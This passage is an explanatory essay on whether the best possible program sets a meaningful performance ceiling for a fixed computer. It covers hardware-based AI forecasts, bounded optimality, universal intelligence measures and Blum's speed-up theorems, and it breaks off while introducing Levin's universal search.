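# Do the best possible algorithms set a meaningful upper bound on what a fixed computer can do?

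## What does it mean to say that a computer has a ceiling?

A computer's ceiling is the best performance that any program it can run would reach on a stated set of tasks. The same machine can play chess badly or well, depending on its program, and without a program it does nothing. Anyone who wants to know how capable the machine is, as opposed to its current software, therefore has a reason to ask about the best software it could have. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have asked versions of this question for decades. They could extrapolate hardware growth from past trends, and they hoped that this alone would tell them something about when machines would match people.

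A ceiling applies to a fixed computer, a machine whose speed, memory and internal bandwidth stay the same while its program can change. Adding a second processor or more memory makes a different machine, with a different ceiling.

### Programs, hardware and training

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a kind of problem, such as long division. A program is one or more algorithms written as instructions that a machine can follow. Two programs can reach the same answer with very different amounts of work. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, one program might read from the top, which takes half a million comparisons on average. Another might check the middle name, discard the half that can't contain the target, and repeat, which takes about twenty. "Program" and "software" here also cover trained systems such as neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions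 of numbers adjusted during training.

Three properties of the hardware matter most. The first is speed, which researchers usually measure in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, put the V100, a graphics processor that then cost about $10,000, at roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about 4×10¹⁷.

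A machine's ceiling can't be determined from its FLOP/s figure alone, because it also depends on memory and bandwidth. Memory is the amount of information the machine can hold, and bandwidth is the rate at which it can move that information to where the arithmetic happens. A shortage of either leaves fast processors idle. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, points out that communication can slow big computers down substantially despite their computing capacity. The V100, for example, reads about 10¹² bytes per second from its memory and can perform about a hundred operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A program that needs a fresh byte for every operation will therefore use about one per cent of the processor's arithmetic capacity. Programmers can sometimes trade one resource for another. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich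 lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store every connection in his brain simulation, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

Running a program also takes far fewer resources than finding it. ResNet-152, a neural network that classifies images, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture, and its training took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much. A V100 at full speed would classify the picture in a ten-thousandth of a second but would need more than a day for the training. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, played about five million games against itself in training. The definition of the ceiling includes only the resources needed to run the program. The labour, data, computation and time available for finding or training it are counted separately, as the search budget. A fixed computer can therefore have a very high ceiling even if nobody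 has a large enough search budget to find a program that reaches it.

### The skilled-programmer argument

The case for measuring a machine by its best program runs as follows.

1. What a computer does depends on the program it runs.
2. A poor result may therefore be the programmer's fault, and the result of any one program is an unreliable measure of the machine.
3. An arbitrarily skilled programmer, who could find any program at all, would give the machine the program that performs best on the task in hand.
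4. No other program would get more out of that machine on that task.
5. The machine's capacity for the task is therefore the performance of that best program.

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote his report for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), comes close to this argument in an appendix on what people might mean by the computing power of a brain. He imagines somebody trying to rate an unfamiliar computer in FLOP/s. The computer performs various tasks, but its operations look nothing like FLOPs, and nobody knows how good its programmer was. Counting the FLOP/s needed for its present tasks could underestimate the machine, because the programmer may have left most of its capacity unused. Carlsmith proposes imagining a programmer of unlimited skill instead, and finding the smallest number of FLOP/s that would cover every useful task such a person could get the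 machine to do. When he applies this measure to a V100, it presumably gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is sensible because even a perfect programmer cannot make the V100 perform more than that.

Carlsmith's measure differs from the ceiling in its last step, where it produces a quantity of computation rather than a level of performance. For a V100, his measure gives the number on the data sheet, and a buyer can't learn from that number how well the machine could translate Russian. The ceiling is more useful to know but much harder to find out.

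Carlsmith also restricts the programmer to the mechanisms the machine's designers intended. Without this restriction, "programming" could include rebuilding the device. The line is fairly easy to draw for an ordinary computer but hard to draw for a brain. Programming a brain might mean only teaching it through speech and reading, or it might include directly changing the chemistry and electrical state of neurons. The broader definition would need a rule against remoulding the brain into a different organ. Carlsmith also mentions a concern, which he credits to a discussion with his colleague Ajeya Cotra, that a measure based on perfect programming draws attention to tasks much harder than those people have in mind when they talk about human-level performance. He thinks this is very likely true, but acceptable in a measure of what hardware alone permits.

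The argument depends most on its third step, which assumes that a best program exists and that "best" keeps a definite meaning when the machine has many tasks. A program that fills the whole memory with chess knowledge has no room left for knowledge of Russian. Computer scientists use the term "bounded optimality" for a program that does at least as well as any other the same machine could run in given circumstances, and the exact definition has to specify how to weigh one task against another.

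### Why forecasters wanted such a measure

If a machine's capacity depends on hardware alone, and hardware improves at a steady rate, then a forecaster can predict the year in which machines will be capable of human work. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a well-known forecast of this kind in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Scaling up from the retina, he estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). Computing capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his target. But he doubted that anyone would dedicate a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitating one person, so he forecast when a machine that matched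 the brain would cost about $1,000. On the trend, that would happen in the 2020s.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure, 10¹⁶ calculations per second, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Katja Grace (2015), of the research project AI Impacts, calculated that at 2015 prices, hardware matching Moravec's estimate of the brain would cost about $3 an hour to run, and hardware matching Kurzweil's about $1,000. She also disagreed with Moravec about the price threshold. A machine that could replace a worker on $50 an hour for three years would be worth about $1 million, so she expected somebody to build one at that price. Even with the same brain estimate and price trend, this change made the date a little over a decade earlier.

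Moravec's forecast has held up well on speed. Grace converts his 100 million MIPS into about 3×10¹³ FLOP/s, and at the V100's price in 2020, that much computing speed cost roughly $3,000. But the V100 has only about one three-thousandth of the memory Moravec assumed, which was one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between its nerve cells. By 2009 Moravec had grown more cautious, writing that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years because cost reductions had slowed. Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown.

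Critics replied that hardware might arrive long before anyone knew what to run on it. Moravec's examples of progress in step with computer speed came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. In comments published with Moravec's paper, the economist Robin Hanson observed that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought them limited by processing power, and had chosen problems they thought limited by how much a program knew. Progress on those problems might not follow the price of chips. Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence, said that speed and the proper structure of the machine were both necessary. He recalled that the fifth-generation computer project had advertised its logical inferences per second and had produced little.

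Moravec's first answer was that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time. He argued that AI researchers had made little progress from 1960 to 1990, when they worked with about 1 MIPS. The power available to each program then rose to 500 MIPS by 1998, and robots went from being unable to cross a room reliably in the 1980s to driving across the country. His second answer was that engineers could develop the software by trial and error, as evolution had produced natural intelligence. Evolution had taken at most about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", moving in small steps that each brought some advantage.

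The second answer gives a reason to think that suitable programs can be found, but not an estimate of how soon. Moravec worked out a small model of the timing for Hanson. He supposed a thousand researchers, each with an ordinary workstation, whose computers would reach the required power in year 20. Dismissing all but ten researchers and buying supercomputers for those ten would bring that date forward to year 14. Moravec did not believe that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, since many discoveries depend on luck "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He thought hardware set the pace, but in his model the date of success also depended on how many people were searching.

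Kurzweil devoted the fourth chapter of his book to software. In response to the objection, he proposed taking the design from the brain, region by region, and pointed to work by Lloyd Watts and colleagues, who had built functional simulations of parts of the human auditory system. This shortens the search if neuroscientists can work out what each region does, so the objection becomes a question about how fast neuroscience advances.

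Grace describes the two extremes of this dispute. At one, the brain uses easy algorithmic ideas, and someone will write a good program almost as soon as they have enough hardware and try. At the other, the brain has "big algorithmic secrets", and no realistic amount of hardware would help without them. She adds that if hardware passed the human level uneventfully, that would rule out the first extreme and begin to count against views close to it. To use that evidence, however, a forecaster must know what counts as human-level hardware, and her 2015 estimates of its cost ranged from $3 to $1 trillion an hour.

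### The most a machine can do, and the least machine that can do it

The question about the ceiling is how well a given computer could perform. Moravec and Kurzweil instead asked how small a computer could be and still do what a person does. People often confuse the two questions, partly because an answer to one constrains the other.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second on purpose-built chips. Chess programs on general-purpose computers spent about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Moravec calculated that a general-purpose machine would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match it. Given enough memory and bandwidth, a 3-million-MIPS machine is therefore sufficient for chess at Deep Blue's level, and a smaller one might be too. The ceiling for the 3-million-MIPS machine, meaning the best chess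 that any program could play on it, is at least Deep Blue's level.

Now suppose that a programmer finds a way to play equally well with a tenth of the instructions, so that a machine of 300,000 MIPS is enough. This shows that the smaller machine's ceiling is at least at Deep Blue's level. The machine could have played this well all along, but nobody knew how to program it to do so, so the discovery did not raise its ceiling.

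Showing that a machine's ceiling is below some level takes a different kind of evidence. If a mathematician proved that no program could play at Deep Blue's level on fewer than 1,000 MIPS (an invented figure), every slower machine would have a ceiling below that level. Where machines differ only in size, a machine's ceiling reaches a given level if and only if the machine is at least as large as the smallest one that can reach it. Real machines differ in speed, memory and bandwidth, so a task may have several "smallest" machines, such as one with a fast processor and little memory and another with a slower processor and more memory.

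A working example, such as the brain or any program already written, shows that some amount of computation is enough for a task, but not how little would be enough. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge across a river that already has one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough, but we can't learn the minimum by counting them.

### Five tests

A computer's ceiling is an upper bound by definition, because no program can outperform the best program that runs on the same machine. People can dispute whether the bound is informative. An insurer, for example, learns nothing from the fact that no human will live for a million years. Five tests separate an informative ceiling from an uninformative one.

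1. *Is it well defined?* Somebody has to state the machine, the tasks, the scoring rule and what counts as a program. If two reasonable people can fill these in differently and get different ceilings, there is no single number to argue about.
2. *Does a best program exist?* For every program there might be a slightly better one, just as there is no largest number below 1. The skilled programmer would then have nothing to choose.
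3. *Can anyone know its level?* A ceiling may exist although nobody can calculate it or even place it between useful limits.
4. *Is it close to what programs reach?* If good programs already come within a few per cent of the ceiling, it says a great deal about what to expect from further work. If it lies a million times higher, almost any improvement remains possible.
5. *Does it help to date or limit anything?* A forecaster wants to rule out some capability on some machine, or to say by when it will appear. Carlsmith is doubtful about the dates. Someone who knows that a task is impossible below a certain number of FLOP/s knows that it will not happen before those FLOP/s are available. Once they are, he writes, the question of when people will manage the task "is still wide open".

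## How can the ceiling be defined exactly?

Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) argues that when the machine is fixed and only the program can vary, a designer should aim for bounded optimality, meaning a program that scores at least as high as any other the machine can run. That program's score is the machine's ceiling. Other researchers had used the term since the 1980s, but the paper defined it exactly enough to prove that a particular program is bounded-optimal.

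### From behaviour to programs

The first definitions describe behaviour without referring to a machine. An agent is anything that receives observations and acts on them, such as a chess computer or a robot. Time passes in steps, and an *agent function*, f, assigns an action to every possible history of observations up to the present step. One available action is to do nothing, since the agent may still be thinking. The function specifies only what the agent does at each step, regardless of how it chooses its actions.

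An environment, E, consists of a set of states, a starting state and two rules. One rule determines the next state from the current state and the agent's action. The other determines what the agent observes in each state. An agent function and an environment therefore determine the whole history of events, and a utility function, U, assigns that history a score. The designer chooses U, which in chess might be the number of points won over a series of games. Russell and Subramanian call the environment and the utility function together a task environment.

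The machine's *architecture*, M, is a fixed interpreter. It takes a program l, the program's internal state and the latest observation, runs the program for one time step, and returns a new internal state and an action. Hardware can execute only a finite number of instructions in one step, so the program often hasn't finished computing an action when the step ends. In that case, the action is null or repeats the previous one. L_M is the set of all programs that M can run.

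Every program in L_M produces an agent function when it runs on M. Feasible(M) is the set of all agent functions produced this way, and it excludes many agent functions. Feasibility is stricter than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right output, but it is feasible on M only if a program running on M gives that output at the right time. For example, a program that takes a century to work out a chess move may compute the right one, but too late to play it in a tournament.

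Finally, V(l, M, E) is the score of the history that results when program l runs on machine M in environment E. A designer who is unsure which environment the program will face gives each one a probability and takes the average score. The bounded-optimal program, l_opt, is the member of L_M with the highest V, and the ceiling is the value it reaches:

ceiling of M in E = the maximum of V(l, M, E) over all programs l in L_M

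Several programs may tie for first place, but the ceiling is still a single number.

### Why older standards fail on a real machine

Economists and AI researchers already had standards of ideal behaviour. Russell and Subramanian compare these standards using the example of a personal computer playing chess against grandmasters under tournament time limits.

Perfect rationality means following the best agent function, feasible or not. A perfectly rational chess player makes the move with the highest expected return in every position, without taking any time to think. This standard does not depend on M, so it sets the same upper bound for a pocket calculator and a supercomputer and cannot be used to tell them apart. Russell and Subramanian claim that no possible program could play this way.

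An agent is calculatively rational if it eventually returns the move that would have been right when it started thinking. A program that searches every line of play to the end of the game meets this standard, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on time. In *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021) describe calculative rationality as a requirement on computability but not on complexity (the amount of computation needed).

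Metalevel rationality comes closer. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a version of it in 1971, which he called "type II rationality". For each decision, the agent must find the best combination of calculation and action, taking into account the time the calculation uses. In chess, it would examine exactly the positions that lead to the best move it can find in the time available. But choosing those positions also takes computation, often more than the original problem. If the standard ignores this extra computation, there may be no real program that can meet it. If the standard counts it, the agent must also decide how much computation to use for choosing, which is the same kind of problem again.

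Bounded optimality avoids the regress because it compares whole programs. Each program includes its way of deciding what to calculate, and because time passes in the environment while the program runs, V reflects all the time it spends. The standard is also achievable, because the machine can run every candidate program.

A different approach would be to subtract a penalty for computation from the score. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) distinguishes this approach from looking for the best solution within a restricted class. The ceiling is defined in the second way. A fixed computer already has a limit on what it can do per second, so there is no need to invent a penalty for computation within that limit.

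### Why a best program must exist

Suppose the chess computer has 8 megabytes of program memory. That is 8 × 2²⁰ bytes of 8 bits each, or 2²⁶ bits (about 67 million). Each bit is either 0 or 1, so the memory can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of these programs do nothing sensible, and far fewer play legal chess, but each has some expected score against the grandmasters. Because the number of programs is finite, at least one of them has the highest expected score.

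The argument requires finite memory. If memory were unlimited, longer and longer programs might score 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, with none reaching 1. Speed-up theorems establish something similar about running times for certain problems whose inputs can grow without limit, but a finite set of programs cannot contain an endless series of improvements.

The proof doesn't show which program is best. Russell and Subramanian joke that they are "not yet ready to announce the identity" of the best chess program for the 8-megabyte machine. The number of candidates has 20 million digits, so nobody could try them all. The definition also doesn't restrict how the best program works, so much of it might be a lookup table, a stored list of answers that replaces computing them.

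### A machine small enough to solve

We can work out the ceiling by hand if the machine is simple enough. Russell and Subramanian describe one that can run only three decision rules, in any order. Rule r1 takes 2 seconds and recommends an action with an expected reward, or quality, of 0.2. Rule r2 takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and r3 takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. At the deadline, the machine takes the action recommended by the best rule it has finished, or gets no reward if it has finished none.

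With a known deadline, the best program is the single highest-quality rule that finishes in time. The ceiling is therefore 0.2 for a deadline of 4 seconds, 0.5 for 6 seconds and 0.7 for 8 seconds.

Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. A program that runs r1 and then r2 finishes r1 after 2 seconds and r2 after 7. The chance that neither has finished by the deadline is 20 per cent, that only r1 has finished is 50 per cent, and that both have finished is 30 per cent. The expected score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The same calculation for the other programs gives the last column below.

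| Program | Deadline at 4 s | Deadline at 6 s | Deadline at 8 s | Any time from 0 to 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| r2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| r3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| r1, then r2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| r1, then r3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| r2, then r3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Ceiling** | **0.2** | **0.5** | **0.7** | **0.25** |

Running all three rules in order also gives 0.25, because r3 would finish after 14 seconds, too late to affect the result. So the same machine has a different ceiling in each of the four task environments.

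The last column also shows why averaging a machine's ceilings on separate tasks doesn't give its overall ceiling. If the machine had each deadline in advance, it could use the right rule every time and would average 0.37. Without that information, it has to use one program for all deadlines, and can average at most 0.25.

Russell and Subramanian applied the method to a simulated mail sorter, which has to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives. An existing sorter used a single neural network. They supposed that the designer had forty networks, of which the slower ones were more accurate, and looked for the best sequence to run. Forty networks allow about a trillion sequences in order of increasing quality, but Russell and Subramanian's algorithm finds the best one in roughly a million steps by building it up from shorter sequences. When letters arrived at about six a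 minute, the best sequence did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware.

Both results are ceilings for a restricted set of programs. The three-rule machine can run only its three rules, but a real computer could also run rules nobody has written yet. The best arrangement of known components therefore gives only a lower bound on a real computer's ceiling.

### Allowing for a faster machine

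Exact bounded optimality is fragile because a slightly faster processor may make a different program the best one, and a proof about one machine may not hold for the next. Complexity theorists, who study how the resources a task needs grow with its size, avoid this problem by ignoring constant factors. For example, they care whether the work of sorting n items grows in proportion to n² or to n log n, but not whether each step takes one instruction or two.

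Russell and Subramanian define *asymptotic bounded optimality* in the same spirit. In the version for average scores, a program l qualifies if there is some constant k such that, for every rival program l′,

V(l, kM, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E)

Here kM is the machine M made k times faster, or given k times as much memory. Program l on the improved machine must do at least as well as any program on the original. A worst-case version compares the lowest scores across environments of equal complexity and counts only environments above some minimum complexity. The constant applies to the machine's speed because these programs control how long they compute. Letting one run k times longer would interfere with that control, and slowing down the whole environment would have the same effect as speeding up the machine but would be less realistic.

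Given this allowance, a designer can build one program that works for any deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. On the three-rule machine, this means running nothing, then r1, then r1 again, then r3. If the deadline may fall at any time from 0 to 10 seconds, this program scores only 0.16, because r3 finishes after 11 seconds. On a machine four times as fast, r3 finishes after 2.75 seconds and the score rises to 0.55, well above the original machine's ceiling of 0.25.

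A program can therefore be asymptotically bounded-optimal and still fall far short of the ceiling for the machine it runs on. The definition allows any constant factor, although Russell and Subramanian say they would not be happy with an enormous one. At the doubling times Moravec reported, between one and two years, a factor of four equals two to four years of hardware progress, and a factor of a million equals twenty to forty. The worst-case version also guarantees nothing about tasks below the minimum complexity, which might include every task people care about.

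The inequality still has a practical use. If someone has proved that a program qualifies with a particular k, its average score on a machine k times as fast is an upper bound on the original machine's ceiling. In the three-rule case the bound is 0.55, which is correct but more than twice the true value. An experiment can measure the score, but k has to be proved because it must work against every rival program, including those nobody has written.

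### One score for every environment

All these ceilings belong to particular tasks. A forecaster who wants to know how capable a machine is in general would prefer a single score covering everything. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a score of this kind for any agent, whether human, animal or machine. In their framework the agent interacts with an environment that pays out rewards, with a total of at most 1. The expected total for agent π in environment μ is V(π, μ), and the universal intelligence of the agent is

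Υ(π) = the sum, over all computable environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short program can print it, while most random strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

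On Legg and Hutter's measure, Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude learning program that records which actions have brought reward, and usually repeats the best of them, scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, scores highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

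AIXI's score is an upper bound on universal intelligence, but not a useful ceiling for a computer. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes, AIXI's ideal policy does not account for the agent's own computation. The bound is therefore the same for every machine, as was the bound set by perfect rationality.

The ceiling is a property of a particular machine, so its definition has to include that machine's computing limits. Legg and Hutter deliberately left such limits out of their definition of intelligence, calling them "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if the limits are an unavoidable part of reality, there is no need to mention them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful form of computation, it would be odd to say that the resulting machines were not intelligent. Nor would people call a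 rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. This is a reasonable argument about the word "intelligence", but it doesn't justify leaving a machine's limits out of its ceiling.

We can easily combine the two approaches by keeping Legg and Hutter's score but taking the maximum only over programs that M can run. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) starts from a combination of this kind. It allows an agent a fixed number of computation steps per interaction and a fixed amount of memory for its code and data. The agent may rewrite its own program while it runs, within those limits, and the best agent is the one whose starting program leads to the highest expected score. This definition is uncomputable, but the agent that satisfies it is an ordinary program that a computer with those resources could run.

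Orseau and Ring then object that this agent still exists outside its world, since nothing in the environment can interrupt its processor or damage its memory. In their final definition, the environment itself computes the agent. In their simplest example, the environment is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, and the agent is a patch of those cells. Its score depends on how long a certain pattern, its "heart", survives stray patterns that drift in from outside. The definition needs no separate time limit, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets. It limits only the length of the starting program. Without that limit, the best program might be infinitely long, since it would have to prepare for every possible world.

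This is more realistic, but the computer is no longer fixed. After the first step, Orseau and Ring's agent may grow beyond its original length and improve the device it runs on. In the real world, it might buy a second processor. Their definition therefore gives the best that a starting program of limited length can achieve in a given world, whereas the ceiling is the best that a fixed computer can achieve. Their earlier version, which sets limits on time and memory, matches the ceiling.

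### Does the choice of weights make the number arbitrary?

A single score across many environments depends on how much each one counts. Legg and Hutter could not weight infinitely many environments equally, so they appealed to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. People asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter argue that an agent that prefers simple explanations should do well on average if simple environments count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

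Even someone who accepts the principle has to choose a language in which to measure simplicity. The length of the shortest description depends on the *reference machine*, the abstract computer that runs it. Any such machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so changing machines alters each length by a limited number of bits. But even a few bits can change the ceiling. Suppose the three-rule machine will face a deadline of either 4 or 8 seconds. If the two deadlines count equally, r3 scores 0.35 and r1 scores 0.2. A ten-bit change could multiply the relative weight of the 4-second deadline by 1,024. Then r3 would score less than 0.001, r1 would still score 0.2, and the machine's ceiling would drop from 0.35 to about 0.2.

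Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings can change with the reference machine. They proposed restricting the choice to simple machines, and expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that with an unfavourable choice of weights, AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum, while any computable way of behaving can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. For example, the shortest programs on a reference machine might describe worlds that permanently stop rewarding any agent that departs from one pointless routine. An agent that follows the routine would then score very well.

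Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains why this problem does not affect prediction in the same way. When a program only predicts a computable sequence, changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. No such bound is possible for AIXI. A natural remedy is to require a reference machine that some standard machine can simulate with a short program, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine. Averaging over all the machines does not solve the problem either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts weights on the reference machines and shows that including all of them gives the same class of weightings as before.

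One way to defend a single score is to stop claiming that it is universal. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, the designer supplies the environments, their probabilities and the scoring rule, because these define the problem the machine is meant to solve. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) similarly replaces Legg and Hutter's infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a stated weight. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) uses a different measure and argues that the measure's dependence on a chosen domain is "not a defect" because intelligence always concerns some domain of inputs and outputs.

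Orseau and Ring suggest basing the weights on what people know about the actual world. This would answer Hibbard's (2014) complaint in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that many agents would do better than AIXI on Earth because they start out knowing something about it, even though no agent can beat AIXI in one environment without doing worse in another. But Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about the universe to write down the right weights.

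With these replies, the ceiling still works as a measure relative to stated tasks, but I see no way for them to make it a number that doesn't depend on anyone's choice.

Some comparisons, however, hold under any weighting. If one machine can do everything another can, at the same moments, its ceiling is at least as high in every task environment. A set of tasks can also limit the ceiling's value even when people disagree about the weights. For example, the ceiling of the three-rule machine lies between 0.2 and 0.7 no matter how a forecaster divides the weight among deadlines of 4, 6 and 8 seconds.

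## Is there always a fastest algorithm, and could a program find it?

A machine with finite memory always has a best program, but in the theory of algorithms, memory is usually unlimited and programs and inputs can be any length. Under those assumptions, some problems have no fastest program.

### Problems without a fastest program

The first proof came from Blum (1967), in *A machine-independent theory of the complexity of recursive functions*. His speed-up theorem concerns functions that turn one whole number into another. Let T_i(n) be the number of steps that program i takes on input n, and choose any computable function r, however fast it grows. Then there is a computable function f such that for every program i that computes f, another program j also computes f and

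T_i(n) ≥ r(T_j(n)) for almost all n

Suppose r(t) is 2^t. On any input where the inequality holds and program i takes 2^1000 steps, program j takes at most 1,000. The theorem also applies to j, so some third program is faster than j by the same margin on almost all inputs, and so on without end. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) states that there is "no even nearly optimal algorithm" for such a problem.

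"Almost all" inputs means all but finitely many, and there can be a huge number of exceptions. Program j might be slower than program i on every input up to 10^1000 and faster only after that. *Ten Years of Speedup* (van Emde Boas, 1975), a survey of the subject, mentions this as a common reason for thinking the theorem has no bearing on practical computing.

The easiest proof to follow is in Hartmanis and Hopcroft's *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity* (1971). They count memory cells instead of steps, then show that the result carries over to time. They number all programs and define a sequence of thresholds by h(1) = 1 and h(n) = r(h(n−1)) + 1. With r(t) = 2^t, the thresholds are 1, 3, 9, 513 and then about 10^154.

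They define f one input at a time. At input n, they look for the lowest-numbered program i below n that has not yet been struck off and that produces an answer using fewer than h(n−i) cells. They set f(n) to that answer plus one, so program i gives the wrong value for f(n), and they strike it off. If they find no such program, they set f(n) to 0. Any program i that computes f must therefore use at least h(n−i) cells on all but finitely many inputs, because otherwise it would eventually be struck off.

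This requirement is much weaker for programs with high numbers. At input 6, the threshold is about 10^154 cells for program 1, 513 for program 2 and 9 for program 3. The obvious way to compute f is to repeat the whole construction, which uses most of its memory to test the first few programs. But Hartmanis and Hopcroft can strike each program off only once, so beyond some input v they never strike off any of the first k programs again. A better program for f can therefore store the answers for inputs up to v in a table, then test only the programs numbered above k for larger inputs. It needs at most h(n−k) cells. For any program i that computes f, taking k = i + 1 gives a program that beats it by the margin r.

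A function like this has no maximally efficient algorithm, so its difficulty can't be defined as the running time of its best program. Hartmanis and Hopcroft illustrate this with two computers, one unimaginably fast and the other performing one operation every hundred years. If the function has a large enough speed-up, then for every program on the fast computer, some program on the slow one finishes sooner on all inputs beyond some size.

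### How common are such problems?

In *Speedup for Natural Problems and Noncomputability*, Monroe (2009) notes that Blum's functions are artificial, built only to have this property, and asks whether any natural problems share it. Some researchers suspect a slight speed-up for multiplying large whole numbers and for multiplying matrices (rectangular grids of numbers). One family of matrix methods, derived from an algorithm by Volker Strassen, has no best member. There may be a larger speed-up for recognising tautologies, the logical formulas that are true whatever their parts stand for. Proving the version of this speed-up that Monroe studies would also prove that P ≠ NP, the best-known open conjecture in the field, so a proof is unlikely soon.

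On the other hand, many functions do have a nearly best program. Hartmanis and Hopcroft show that for every sufficiently large running time, there is a function that a program can compute in that time but not in very much less. Still, *Recursive Baire Classification and Speedable Functions* (Calude, Istrate and Zimand, 1992) shows that the set of functions with a speed-up, which have no nearly best program, is not "small" by a topological measure of size.

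### Why the chain ends on a fixed computer

Even for one of Blum's functions, there is a limit to how fast a fixed computer can be, because only finitely many of the ever faster programs fit in its memory. The number of steps on any single input is also a whole number, so a running time of 1,000 steps can be improved at most 999 times. The last of these programs that fits might not be the fastest on every input, since one program might be fastest for even numbers and another for odd ones. Which program is best then depends on the scoring rule.

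A fixed computer can also handle only inputs of limited size. Blum's inequality holds only for inputs beyond some size, which may be more than a given machine can even read. Hartmanis and Hopcroft also say that people usually want a function's value for one input or a limited range of them, so a faster running time "almost everywhere" isn't quite what a practical computer scientist wants.

Van Emde Boas describes two ways of writing the faster program. The programmer can store the whole table of early answers, which makes the program fast on practically every input, but nobody can predict how large the program will be. Alternatively, the programmer can store only how many of the first k programs will ever be struck off, and the program identifies them as it runs. This version stays small, but it is slow over an initial range of inputs whose length nobody knows. Claus Schnorr proved that for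 large enough speed-ups there is no general way to limit both the size of the faster program and the number of inputs on which it is slow. A fixed computer has limited memory and time, so it may be unable to use either version.

### Could a program find the faster one?

Blum (1971), in *On effective procedures for speeding up algorithms*, proved that, for large speed-ups, no program can take any program for f and return a faster one. In an earlier paper, he showed that no program can print a list of programs for f that includes, for every program for f, a much faster one. If one could, running the whole list in parallel would give a program for f about as fast as any on the list, so the list would contain nothing much faster than that program. Blum first thought this also ruled out a method for speeding up one program at a time. According to van Emde Boas, he admitted the mistake in the 1971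 paper and gave a correct proof.

In Hartmanis and Hopcroft's construction, nobody can tell when the table is long enough, because some of the first k programs will never be struck off and no general method can identify them in advance. The faster program is among a finite set of candidates, but nobody can tell which one is right, and the others give a few wrong answers.

Blum did find a method that works if finitely many errors are acceptable. It produces a program that looks for a faster one while it runs and makes only a limited number of mistakes before it succeeds. But a fixed computer only ever receives finitely many inputs, so those mistakes could affect all of them.

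These proofs depend on unlimited inputs. With a finite machine and a finite set of tasks, the only obstacle to finding the best program is the amount of computation the search requires, and some search methods require much less than others.

### Levin's universal search

Leonid Levin published a general search method in 1973. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, based on a 2021 talk, he recalls that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov thought the idea was too abstract. Kolmogorov was more interested in another result, but he agreed to let Levin include the method in the paper with that result.

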